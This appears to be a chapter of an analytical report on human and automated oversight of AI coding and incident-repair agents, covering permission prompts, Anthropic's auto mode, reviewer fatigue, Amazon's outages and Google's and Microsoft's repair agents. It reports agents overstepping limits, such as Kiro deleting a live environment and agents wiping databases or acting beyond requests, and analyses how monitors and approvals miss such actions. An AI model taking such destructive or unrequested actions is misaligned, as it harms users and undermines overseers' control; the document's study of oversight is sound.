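A sandbox also limits only what the agent does while it is working, not what its code does later. An agent might write a nightly job to delete expired accounts and get the date comparison backwards. The sandbox allows the agent to write that file because it belongs in the project folder. The harm starts when someone releases the job to production, where it runs with the app's own permissions. Anthropic notes that isolation reduces the impact of a breach without eliminating the risk, and that an agent with write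 access to a project can still modify the project's code.

Some tasks can't be done entirely in an isolated environment. A database change is useful only once it reaches the live database, and a repair to a broken server has to happen on that server. On Replit, changes go live through the publish button. In Claude Code, the agent may ask to run a command outside the sandbox or to connect to a new domain. Netlify lets a team choose when changes go live. With automatic publishing, merging the pull request also applies the database change to production, so the code reviewer gives the last approval, perhaps without realising it. Otherwise, Netlify waits until someone publishes the new version by hand.

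## How well people catch dangerous commands: the 2026 permission-prompt study

A permission prompt shows the user the command an agent wants to run, but it prevents harm only if the user recognises a bad command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 86% of 1,053 people approved a clearly dangerous command.

Anthropic wanted to know whether it could safely drop most of these prompts. Its alternative, auto mode, uses a second AI model to check the agent's actions and block those it classifies as dangerous. On 14 August 2026, a week after publishing the results, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans.

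### One swapped prompt

A research vendor recruited the testers for what they understood to be a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm. Anthropic compared the testers' answers with auto mode's verdicts on the same commands.

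The testers refused the command 143 times out of 1,053, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked it 937 times, or 89%. Anthropic reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, while people refused 6 that auto mode allowed. By subtraction, both stopped the command 137 times and both allowed it 110 times.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Person refused it** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
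| **Person approved it** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The programmer Simon Willison pointed out that auto mode still let 11% of the commands through. People refused only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, about 5%, so requiring both approvals would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937.

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed level. Approval fatigue would produce this drop, but the early and late figures come from different people, because each tester saw only one swapped prompt. Anthropic doesn't say whether it assigned the timing at random. Fatigue also can't explain most of the misses, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even near the start.

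Some testers may not have understood the prompts they were reading. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) links 31 of the 290 incident reports it analyzes to prompts that show a command without its effects. For example, a prompt for `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever that file contains.

The testers were also working with unfamiliar code, and a deleted file wouldn't have affected them, so 13.6% may understate how well developers protect their own systems. But they knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual. Having something at stake isn't always enough, either. The owner of DataTalks.Club didn't object as he watched a command run that deleted his database. It's also unclear how expert the testers were, because they are "paid professional testers" in Anthropic's text but "paid developers" in the chart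 caption that Willison quotes.

Anthropic commissioned the study and sells the product that came out ahead. Its announcement doesn't list the dangerous commands or give the number of harmless ones that the testers and auto mode refused. That number matters because a reviewer who refused everything would catch 100% of the dangerous commands. Auto mode probably doesn't refuse everything, since Anthropic reported in March that auto mode had wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions sampled from its employees' ordinary work.

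I would therefore be wary of treating 13.6% as a constant of human attention.

Even if developers working on their own systems caught four times as many dangerous commands as these testers did, they would still miss almost half.

### What a 97% approval rate means

Anthropic says people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in everyday use, and takes this as a sign that many of them approve by reflex. The figure alone is weak evidence of that, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of prompts if 97% of the commands were harmless.

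OpenAI's experience supports this objection. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes a similar replacement for prompts in Codex, in which a separate agent, not subject to fatigue, decides whether to approve requests to act outside the sandbox. In the paper's illustration of internal use, 720 of 10,000 actions would have interrupted a person, and the reviewing agent approved 713 (99%) of them.

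Anthropic found that 62% of users had turned permission prompts off at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with prompts off. In a separate count of standing approval rules, 5% of users allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules that in practice permit almost anything, such as allowing any command that starts with `python`. Trębacz and colleagues found the same kind of rule among a sizable minority at OpenAI. A tool that learns from past answers could make this worse. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference.

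Experienced users seem to rely less on approving each action and more on interrupting the agent. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports earlier Anthropic data in which new users auto-approved every action in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for new users. Interrupting can work when a long refactoring job starts to go wrong, but it would not have saved PocketOS's database, which was deleted in nine seconds.

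People are much more critical when the agent shows them a plan. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. They also object to finished work. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) analysed almost 18,000 real coding sessions and found that Claude Code users interrupted the agent or pushed back after about half of their prompts. A rejected plan isn't necessarily dangerous, since the user may just prefer another design. But users see a plan once, in ordinary language, and can judge it against what they know they want.

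Developers seem to like being asked at such points. *Hedwig* (2026) surveyed 21 experienced users, and 11 preferred check-ins at key milestones. But an agent can carry out a sensible plan with a bad command. Someone who approves "remove the old test data" still doesn't know which database the agent will connect to.

### Independent experiments with reviewers

Researchers outside the AI companies have found higher catch rates in easier conditions. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv and asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable, so the request looks fine to anyone who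 doesn't know how the agent made the file.

With an ordinary prompt, volunteers approved 55% of the unsafe requests. When the prompt also showed the user's original restriction and a full log of the agent's steps, they approved 32.5%. A version that stated the combined consequence in one sentence, such as that the attachment came from raw invoice rows, lowered this to 24.2%. The difference between the last two results could be due to chance, but the overall trend suggests that better information helps. The median decision time also rose from 16 seconds to 33, and volunteers refused 14% of the legitimate requests instead of 8%.

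People with an ordinary prompt caught 45% of unsafe requests here, compared with 13.6% in Anthropic's study. Part of the difference is probably that unsafe requests were much rarer in Anthropic's study, where testers met one bad command in a session of otherwise routine prompts. Here, half the requests were unsafe, and reviewing them was the volunteers' only task.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to rule on every action approved 40% of the excessive ones. For another group, an AI model let 8 harmless actions through and asked participants to rule on the other 10, including all 7 excessive ones. This group approved 46% of the excessive actions, despite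 having fewer prompts to read.

Cutting the number of prompts therefore didn't make people stricter, at least in a session too short for much fatigue. Some of the approvals may not have been mistakes. Among those asked about everything, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which is harmless, but only 21% let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. A third group, who could set rules in advance, chose "ask me" for 81% of the rules and then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about.

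People also miss a lot when they review code, which takes longer than reviewing a command. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers a coding agent that sometimes produced a defect the automated checks didn't detect. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 defects. In 79% of the misses, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent almost 11 minutes on the tasks where they caught the defect and about 6 on the others. Beginners caught 17% of the defects and advanced programmers caught 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

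The instructions had warned participants that passing the checks did not prove the code correct, but in practice developers often assume that it does. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and report that the developers' habits included treating test results as guarantees of correctness.

People also seem to become less alert as soon as the agent gets something right, though the samples are small. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when one faultless task came in between.

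The best evidence from real work is *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), which followed 400 people reviewing agents' pull requests on GitHub. Reviewers approved 27.9% of the pull requests in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while their comments on the code fell by 22%. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same repositories fell over the period, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. Yu and colleagues think habituation is the best explanation, but they didn't measure the quality of the agents' code, which may have improved enough to justify more approvals and fewer comments.

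### What the automated check misses

Auto mode's 89% was measured on commands chosen because they were clearly dangerous. In Anthropic's March test, auto mode missed about nine (17%) of 52 overeager actions from employees' real sessions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The sample also includes only actions that an employee refused or someone later flagged, so it leaves out any that nobody noticed.

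In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, auto mode detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For instance, a user might say "clean up the PR" without meaning that the agent may overwrite the project's history. Yan also cites an outside stress test, AmPermBench, in which automated permission systems missed some excessive actions when the user's request was deliberately ambiguous.

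Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. It had a model grade the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

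Users chose their own mode, so those who chose auto mode may have been more skilled or doing safer work. Looking only at flagged sessions can also skew the comparison. Suppose each mode has 1,000 sessions, six of them harmful, and the safety systems flag 100 manual sessions and 250 auto ones, including all the harmful ones. The harmful share of flagged sessions would be 6% in manual mode and 2.4% in auto mode, even though both modes did the same amount of harm. The result is encouraging for auto mode, but it can't show that switching modes prevented any harm.

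In March, Anthropic wrote that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action. The August experiment suggests that few people do, which makes the default easier to defend. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Trębacz and colleagues say that OpenAI's version does not guarantee security either.

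Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that Cursor, the editor used at PocketOS, now also has an automated reviewer on by default for new users. They say about 7% of chats in this mode interrupt the user at least once. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its other apps on individual and team plans.

### When a review is worth its cost

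Whether to ask a person depends on what the review can save. A review pays for itself when

chance of error × loss × catch rate > cost of the review.

If an action has a 1-in-1,000 chance of an error that would cost $100,000, the expected loss is $100, and a reviewer who catches 13.6% of errors saves $13.60 on average. If the chance is 1 in 10,000 and the error would cost $1,000, the expected loss is 10 cents and the review saves an average of 1.4 cents.

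Hossain and colleagues' volunteers took a median of 16 seconds with an ordinary prompt, which costs about 41 cents at an assumed $90 an hour. Even with such a poor catch rate, reviewing the riskier action is worth 33 times its cost. Reviewing the routine action costs 30 times what it saves, and it would lose money even with better reviewers, because catching every error would save only 10 cents.

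With the ordinary prompt, the volunteers refused about 8% of legitimate requests. If each wrong refusal wastes $5 of work, that adds roughly 42 cents to the cost per review.

The formula treats each review separately, but *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that every request uses up some of the reviewer's attention, so asking more often can make the outcome less safe. To illustrate with Anthropic's figures, suppose that 50 routine prompts reduce a reviewer's catch rate from 17% to 5%. The next review of the riskier action then saves $5 instead of $17. The 50 routine reviews together save only about 68 cents, so they do more harm than good even without counting the time they take.

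When an automated check screens commands first, human review can prevent only the losses the check misses. In Anthropic's experiment, people caught 6 dangerous commands out of 1,053 that auto mode had allowed. At that rate, a quick look at the riskier action saves 57 cents, barely more than the look costs.

A slower review could still be worthwhile for a change to a production database. For example, if the change has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a $100,000 error, and a ten-minute review catches half of the errors auto mode misses, the review costs $15 and saves about $55 on average. To catch that half, the reviewer would need to see what the command will delete, as was also true at DataTalks.Club.

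## Amazon's outages and the senior-engineer sign-off

Newspapers reported twice in early 2026 that Amazon was adding human review after failures involving AI tools, and later coverage often confused the two stories. One was about AWS Cost Explorer, a cloud service that stopped working in one region in December 2025, and the other was about a run of outages on Amazon's shopping site, which managers discussed in March 2026. Amazon confirms that it introduced a review rule after the Cost Explorer interruption. It denies introducing the stricter rule that newspapers linked to the shopping site, requiring senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes by less experienced colleagues.

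### Kiro and AWS Cost Explorer

In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that AWS engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, change a live system. According to GeekWire's summary of the report, four people familiar with the matter said that Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment" and that the interruption lasted 13 hours. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent resolve the issue without human intervention, and called such outages "entirely foreseeable".

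Deleting and rebuilding is a normal way to repair a disposable component, like the container in HashiCorp's Terraform example. If customers depend on the component, they lose the service until the replacement is ready.

Amazon replied that the cause was user error, specifically a misconfigured role. A role on AWS is a set of permissions that a person or program can take on, and this one evidently allowed too much. Amazon also stressed that the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer contacted the company about it. GeekWire adds that the region was in mainland China. Tech Brew's *A vibe check for AI coding* nevertheless reported in March that Kiro "took down AWS for 13 hours".

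The two accounts of the cause are compatible. The role allowed Kiro to delete the environment, and the newspaper's sources describe how it came to do so. In its statement, Amazon argues that the same fault could have occurred with any developer tool or by hand, much as many readers argued about PocketOS, but it doesn't deny that Kiro chose the deletion. Amazon is right about the permissions, but an engineer with the same role might have chosen a less drastic repair.

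Amazon also called the newspaper's claim of a second AWS incident "entirely false". A spokesperson then told GeekWire that the second event had happened elsewhere in Amazon, so the company was disputing only whether it happened at AWS.

Amazon's new safeguards include "mandatory peer review for production access", but Amazon doesn't explain whether a colleague has to approve the access itself or each change made with it. If colleagues review only the access, they could notice that a role is too broad, but they wouldn't see what an agent later does with a role that looked reasonable. They would have seen the plan to delete a live environment if they had reviewed each change, and would probably have objected.

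### The shopping site and the disputed rule

Amazon's retail site had four high-severity incidents in one week, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). During the worst, shoppers could not check out, see prices or open their accounts for six hours. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Amazon attributed an outage with those symptoms to "a software code deployment". More than 22,000 users complained about that outage on the tracking site Downdetector.

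Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the site's infrastructure, asked staff to attend a normally optional weekly operations meeting on 10 March. The briefing note described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", according to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026), citing the Financial Times. The note listed new uses of generative AI, for which Amazon had not yet fully worked out safeguards, among the contributing factors. Someone removed a reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting. Roytburg writes that the Financial Times saw both versions of the document.

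The rule appears in one sentence of the newspaper's article, *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*. According to the article, Treadwell wrote that someone more senior must approve AI-assisted changes by engineers below senior level.

Amazon rejects most of this. It says that only one of the incidents discussed involved an AI tool, and that none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon calls the cause "unrelated to AI" and blames its own systems for letting a user error spread further than it should have, but by its own account the tool's bad advice contributed to the incident.

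Amazon's count also covers a shorter period than the briefing note. It covers outages from about one week, while the deleted reference, according to Roytburg, concerned a pattern going back to the third quarter of 2025. Both could be accurate if AI played a part in earlier incidents. Amazon says the Financial Times corrected some of its initial claims.

Amazon denies that it introduced new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. It told Rogelberg that junior and mid-level engineers do not need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. There is therefore no good evidence that the sign-off rule took effect, although many headlines reported it as fact.

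Amazon may still have tightened review in another way. Roytburg cites a CNBC report that Treadwell promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop, and Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* describes a temporary programme. Extra checks on all changes to critical systems, whether written by people or AI, would be consistent with Amazon's denials.

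### What a second reader could have caught

The reported rule is a natural response to unreliable code, whether or not Amazon adopted it. The two known mistakes give some idea of how well it would work.

The sign-off rule probably would not have covered the Cost Explorer deletion. It applies to changes by junior and mid-level engineers, and nobody has reported how senior the engineers who used Kiro were. If Kiro acted directly on the live environment, there may also have been no pull request to review.

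It is harder to judge whether sign-off would have prevented the wiki mistake. An engineer who asks an assistant a question and then makes the change by hand might not consider the change AI-assisted, so the rule would depend on engineers reporting where they got an idea. A senior engineer who reviewed the change might have known that the wiki was out of date, but one who read only the changed lines might have found nothing wrong. The expired documents behind the Hong Kong compliance answers posed the same problem.

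The best argument for requiring a second reviewer is that engineers may not review AI-generated code before submitting it. An Amazon engineer told Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*, that people come to rely on AI so much that "they stop reviewing the code altogether". This is one anonymous employee's impression, but where it holds, the colleague who signs off is the first person to read the change.

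People also find faults that automated grading overlooks. Nolan cites a study by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which human reviewers would have rejected half of the AI solutions that had passed a prominent coding test. The reviewers objected to inadequate quality, which covers much more than faults that would cause an outage.

Seniority should help too. In Dissanayake and colleagues' small experiment, advanced programmers caught far more of the hidden defects than beginners. A senior engineer is also more likely to know which other services a change could break. David Loker of CodeRabbit, which sells a code-review tool, told Nolan about AI-written code that looked valid but was based on wrong assumptions about the company's systems. It would have brought down the production database, and Loker thinks it might have passed a quick review. The reviewer therefore needs enough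 time as well as knowledge of the systems.

The rule would also take time from senior engineers, who already spend much of theirs fixing AI output. In a 2025 survey by the cloud company Fastly, nearly 30% of senior engineers said these fixes used up most of the time AI had saved them, compared with 17% of junior engineers.

Whether AI-assisted changes deserve a stricter rule than others depends on how often each kind fails. Tech Brew quotes the analyst Holger Mueller as saying that "the bar for AI code is the human error rate". CodeRabbit reported 1.7 times as many issues in AI-written code as in human-written code across 470 open-source pull requests. The company has an interest in that result, and an issue flagged in review is not the same as a failure in production. If the failure rates were similar, a rule based on authorship would send many harmless changes to senior engineers and let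 dangerous human-written ones through.

### Approvals and failed changes in the DORA surveys

The longest-running evidence on approvals comes from DORA, a research programme that surveys people who build software and has belonged to Google Cloud since 2018. When it began, releases needed extensive planning and approval. Gene Kim, who worked on the early surveys, recalls in the foreword to DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) that releases still caused so much disruption that companies risked them only once a year. The 2013 survey suggested that smaller, much more frequent releases were more reliable.

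DORA's 2019 survey found that teams delivered software more slowly when a change needed approval from a change board or senior manager outside the team. It found no evidence that these teams had fewer failed changes. DORA recommended that a colleague review changes during development instead.

This finding is a reason to doubt that an extra signature makes releases safer, but it applies only partly to Amazon's reported rule. A senior engineer on the same team knows the code better than a board that meets once a week. Organisations may also add approvals because their changes keep failing, which would hide any benefit of the approvals in a survey. The finding also dates from before AI agents wrote code.

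DORA's recent surveys cover AI use and stability rather than approvals. The 2024 survey had 3,000 respondents, according to TechTarget's *Google DORA*. It linked every 25% increase in AI adoption to an estimated 7.2% rise in delivery instability and a 1.5% fall in throughput, the volume and speed of changes reaching production. Instability combines the share of releases that need immediate repair with the share that are unplanned and follow an incident.

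Nearly 5,000 people answered DORA's 2025 survey between 13 June and 21 July, and 90% of them used AI at work. DORA scored each person's AI adoption by how much they relied on AI, how much they trusted its output and how often they turned to it to solve problems. It then compared people whose traits, workplaces and processes were otherwise alike. Those with higher scores reported higher throughput, reversing the 2024 result, but they still reported more instability.

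DORA cautions that these comparisons don't establish causes. The answers are also self-reported and come from a single point in time. The adoption score includes trust in AI, so a developer who distrusts AI and checks every line scores lower than one who accepts the output. Part of the link between adoption and failed changes may therefore reflect weaker checking rather than worse code.

DORA looked for evidence to support the argument that teams using AI can repair faults so quickly that failures matter less, but found none. Instability was associated with poorer products and more burnout regardless of how much AI people used.

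DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) uses the same 2025 survey, so it doesn't show whether stability has improved since. It reports that instability had the second-strongest link with AI use among the outcomes measured, after people's sense of their own effectiveness. DORA infers from this that developers lose less time to instability than they gain from AI, but the two figures are on statistical scales, not in hours, so they don't support that conclusion.

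The 2026 report also includes a sample calculation of what instability might cost. A company makes 50 releases a year, 5% of them fail, and each failure causes four hours of downtime at $100,000 an hour, for a total of $1 million. With AI, it makes 56 releases and 6% fail, which costs $1,344,000. InfoQ (2026) highlights the $344,000 difference in its summary. About $120,000 of it comes from making more releases and the rest from the higher failure rate. DORA assumed the rise from 5% to 6% rather than measuring it.

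DORA expects the instability to be temporary, provided that testing and change approval "scale to handle the increased volume". But the instability was present in both 2024 and 2025, and DORA has no later survey to show that it passes. Testing the reported rule would require comparing AI-assisted changes that a senior engineer approved with ones that nobody senior saw, and none of these surveys makes that comparison.

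### When there are more changes than people can read

Papapanagiotou and colleagues, the Google engineers who expect four to ten times as much code, argue that line-by-line review cannot keep up. An example shows why senior engineers would soon struggle to meet a sign-off rule. Suppose one senior engineer reviews the work of five colleagues, who each make four changes a week, and spends 20 minutes on each change. The table shows the effect of a fourfold and a tenfold increase in changes.

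| Changes per week | Reviewing time at 20 minutes each | Time per change if total reviewing time stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6 hours 40 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 80 | 26 hours 40 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 200 | 66 hours 40 minutes | 2 minutes |

Reviewing 80 changes takes most of a working week, and reviewing 200 takes more than a week. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study spent about six minutes on the tasks where they missed the defect, so a reviewer who spends five minutes on a change is likely to miss many defects even before approval fatigue sets in.

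The growth in code changes that companies have disclosed is less than tenfold. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that Spotify responded by changing its testing, monitoring and rollback capacity. In the talk *AI is an Amplifier* (2026), Harvey, the head of DORA, treats code review as a bottleneck that engineering leaders need to get past.

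Companies that sell development tools publish larger datasets, but these are weak evidence because the data come from their own customers and the conclusions tend to support buying the product. Faros AI's *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* claims that AI assistants are associated with 98% more merged pull requests but only 21% more completed tasks, while companies' overall delivery stays flat. If so, pull request counts greatly overstate the increase in completed work, though each pull request still needs a reviewer. Confident Commit (2026), in *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem*, uses more than 22 million automated test runs from August 2026 on the platform of the testing company CircleCI. Fewer runs on the main version of the code were failing than earlier in the year, but most teams still weren't shipping faster, which the newsletter attributes partly to the effort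 of reviewing changes. Better test results could mean better code, or only code that is better at passing tests.

Approving the design before an agent starts work, as Google's engineers propose, might have worked for Cost Explorer, because an engineer can see the danger in "delete and recreate the environment" without reading any code. It would have helped less with the wiki mistake, because a design based on the same outdated page could also have looked sound.

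A company can also limit detailed review to fewer changes, as "controlled friction" suggests. If one change in twenty affects checkout, prices or customer accounts, the senior engineer with 200 changes a week has ten to read closely, which takes 3 hours and 20 minutes. Those ten are hard to identify in advance. Amazon says its systems let one engineer's error have a broader impact than it should, and a change containing such an error may look minor until someone releases it.

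## When incident-repair agents may act alone: Google and Microsoft

A code change can usually wait for a reviewer, but a broken service keeps failing its users until someone repairs it. The engineer on call may need ten minutes to wake up, read the evidence and approve a fix. Google, Microsoft and AWS all have agents that can diagnose and repair faults in live systems. Google lets its agent make some repairs alone, Microsoft leaves the choice to the customer, and AWS requires approval for every change.

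### Google's five levels

Papapanagiotou and colleagues define five levels of autonomy by which parts of the work a person still does.

| Level | Who investigates | Who approves the repair | Who carries it out | Who handles new problems that need several steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **L0** | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| **L1** | Agent | Person | Person | Person |
| **L2** | Agent | Person | Agent | Person |
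| **L3** | Agent | Agent, in defined scenarios | Agent | Person |
| **L4** | Agent | Agent | Agent | Agent |

This follows their text, but their table differs slightly. It shows monitoring as automated even at L0, and it has a column headed "Mitigate" where the text has approval.

The agent needs human sign-off at L2, but at L3 it can act alone, though only in specific, well-defined scenarios, and people often receive a notification. At L4, it can also deal with incidents that no simple set of instructions covers. It plans several steps, watches their effect, tries another repair or rolls back if the first one fails, and continues until the system is stable.

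Google's incident-repair agent, AI Operator, currently needs an engineer's approval for critical operations (level L2) but repairs minor incidents alone (L3). Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't say how Google distinguishes critical operations from minor incidents. They describe L2 as either a short stage in which people learn to trust the safety checks or a fallback for when a check fails, so they evidently expect routine approvals to become rare.

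### From an alert to a repair

Suppose an online payment service runs in three cells, groups of machines that share its traffic, and one cell starts returning errors. AI Operator receives the alert and runs several investigations in parallel, guided by examples of how engineers handled similar incidents. It concludes that the machines in that cell are faulty and proposes to drain the cell, which means sending its traffic to the other two. Engineers can follow its reasoning on a screen and redirect it at any step. If it can't find the cause, or the problem is outside its limits, it hands the incident to a person along with everything it has found.

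AI Operator cannot drain the cell itself. It sends a request to a separate gateway, Actus, which turns the request into an exact plan and checks it. Actus confirms that the action relates to an open incident, looks for actions in progress that might conflict, verifies that the remaining cells have enough capacity, and does a dry run. It also limits how many such actions can happen at once. The capacity check and the limits follow the same fixed rules for agents and people.

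Whether a repair needs an engineer's approval can depend on the time of day. If three cells are each using 40% of their capacity at noon, draining one raises the other two to 60%. If each is using 62% in the evening, the other two rise to 93%, which leaves almost no reserve. When Actus finds a high risk or an unusual state in production, it downgrades the request from L3 to L2 and asks an engineer to approve it. Google can therefore treat the same type of repair differently from one hour to the next, whereas Dayos, the software company in Singapore's framework, sorted its IT requests in advance by type.

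After the drain, Actus checks that the action itself succeeded, and AI Operator waits for a set period to see whether the alert clears. If it doesn't, AI Operator investigates again and proposes another repair. Watching the alert matters because Actus checks whether a repair is safe, not whether the diagnosis is right. If the real fault were in a shared database, draining a healthy cell at noon would pass every Actus check. The errors would last longer for users, but the drain would not cause a second outage.

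Staff also have what Google calls a "Red Button", which can pause every agent action in progress, block new ones, or withdraw L3 permission from all agents at once. Someone must still recognise that the agents are making things worse, and people must then finish the repair.

That may become harder as engineers do fewer repairs themselves. Papapanagiotou and colleagues call it "counterproductive" to preserve engineers' manual repair skills artificially, and want engineers to design limits and tests for agents instead. But both the downgrade to L2 and the Red Button leave the most dangerous incidents to people. An engineer who has not repaired a service by hand for a year may have little basis for judging an unusual proposal.

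### How an agent earns promotion

A Google agent starts at L2 and moves up for one kind of incident at a time, by matching what experts did in the past. A program called IRM Analyzer arranges chat messages, notes and typed commands from old incidents into a timeline of what the engineers tried. When an on-call engineer declares an incident over, Google's incident software suggests which repair ended it, and the engineer accepts, corrects or rejects the suggestion. Google calls expert-verified records Gold data and uses them to calibrate a larger Silver set that programs have labelled. It treats a third set, Bronze, as rough.

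Google tests its agents every night on recent incidents. A language model grades the investigation, but fixed rules grade the repair, which must match the Gold record exactly. An answer of "roll back" fails because the agent must name the program and the version. An agent advances to L3 or L4 for a given kind of incident only after sustained, statistically significant success with it. The nightly tests also help Google stop new agent versions that perform worse than the old ones.

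Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't publish the pass mark. If it required 95% confidence that an agent is wrong less than 1% of the time, Google would have to see the agent handle about 300 incidents of the same kind without an error (0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.05). Google may have that many examples of a common fault, but most companies won't.

The Gold data may also be less reliable than the name implies. Engineers label an incident just after dealing with it, and accepting the suggested label is the quickest way to finish. People approved most of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, so some of these engineers probably accept wrong labels too. An agent that repeats the mistake would then pass the test. The test also compares the agent's answer with a record instead of carrying out the repair, so Actus has to catch a repair that worked in March but would overload a neighbouring service today.

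### What Google has measured

Google reports two reductions in average time to mitigation, the time it takes to stop an incident from harming users. Both come from tools that help people investigate (L1), so neither shows how well agents repair incidents on their own.

The first tool gives the on-call engineer one likely cause and steps for checking it. It cut the time by 10%. Google measured this with A/B tests, which compare similar work with and without the tool, so the tool probably caused the improvement. The second tool builds a page of relevant graphs, logs and past incidents for each new incident, runs automated checks written by product teams, and lets engineers start a repair from that page. It cut the time by about 44% for "supported incidents", but Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't say what they compared these incidents with. If teams wrote checks for their most familiar faults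 first, the supported incidents may have been easier to speed up.

AI Operator has handled thousands of incidents. Outsiders can examine how Google limits the damage from a wrong repair, but there is no published error rate for AI Operator's autonomous repairs. Papapanagiotou and colleagues show one incident in which it got the cause wrong and failed to stop the harm. A language model then criticised its reasoning and filed a bug report with a plan for improving it.

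### Azure SRE Agent and its two modes

Microsoft sells customers of its Azure cloud a similar agent for site reliability engineering (SRE), the work of keeping large services running. According to Microsoft's *Run Modes*, the agent has a Review mode, in which it proposes a repair and waits for an administrator to approve it, and an Autonomous mode, in which it acts immediately and reports what it did.

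Review mode requires approval only for operations on Azure infrastructure, such as restarting a server. The agent can still send emails, post in Teams or query outside data without asking. It could email customers a wrong explanation of an outage, and nobody could take the email back. Organizations that want approval for such actions have to set it up separately by marking each tool as allowed, forbidden or subject to approval.

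The default settings also conflict with Microsoft's advice to use Review mode for production incidents and security alerts. A new agent starts in Review mode, but customers also write incident response plans, which tell the agent how to handle a particular kind of incident. Each plan has its own mode, which defaults to Autonomous, and the agent's general setting applies only if the plan has no mode. A customer who writes a plan for production incidents and doesn't change the default therefore gets Autonomous mode.

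Permissions reduce the risk. According to Microsoft's *Execute Mitigations*, the agent starts with read-only access, so even in Autonomous mode it can't change anything until the customer gives it more access. If it lacks the permission for a change, it asks an administrator for temporary access and then uses that administrator's credentials. It never runs delete commands in either mode, doesn't access the service where Azure stores passwords and keys, and doesn't change any resource with a read-only lock. These limits would have stopped a deletion like the one at PocketOS, but the agent can still run other commands that can cause harm, such as ones that resize a machine or grant someone access.

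Microsoft advises customers to start in Review mode, watch the agent's proposals for two to four weeks, and then switch to Autonomous mode for the kinds of repair they always approve. A few weeks of approvals is much weaker evidence than Google requires. If a certain fault occurs twice a week, a customer sees at most eight proposals for it in four weeks. Even if all eight were right, the agent could be wrong in up to about 31% of such cases (at 95% confidence). Customers may also approve a repair every time because they have stopped reading the proposals. They would learn more by checking whether each approved repair worked and lasted.

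Microsoft's example shows why it has to last. At 3:47 a.m., an alert reports high memory use on a production server. The agent finds that memory use has been climbing since 1:30 and has reached 94%, that nobody has released new code recently, and that a restart fixed a similar problem in January. It proposes a restart, someone approves, memory use falls to 42%, and the agent reports the incident as resolved. Microsoft writes that the agent "handles everything while you sleep", but in Review mode an administrator has to approve the restart. The restart also doesn't explain why the memory filled up. If a fault in the program is using up memory, the alert will probably return, and an agent with two successful restarts in its memory will have more reason to propose a third.

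### AWS requires approval for every change

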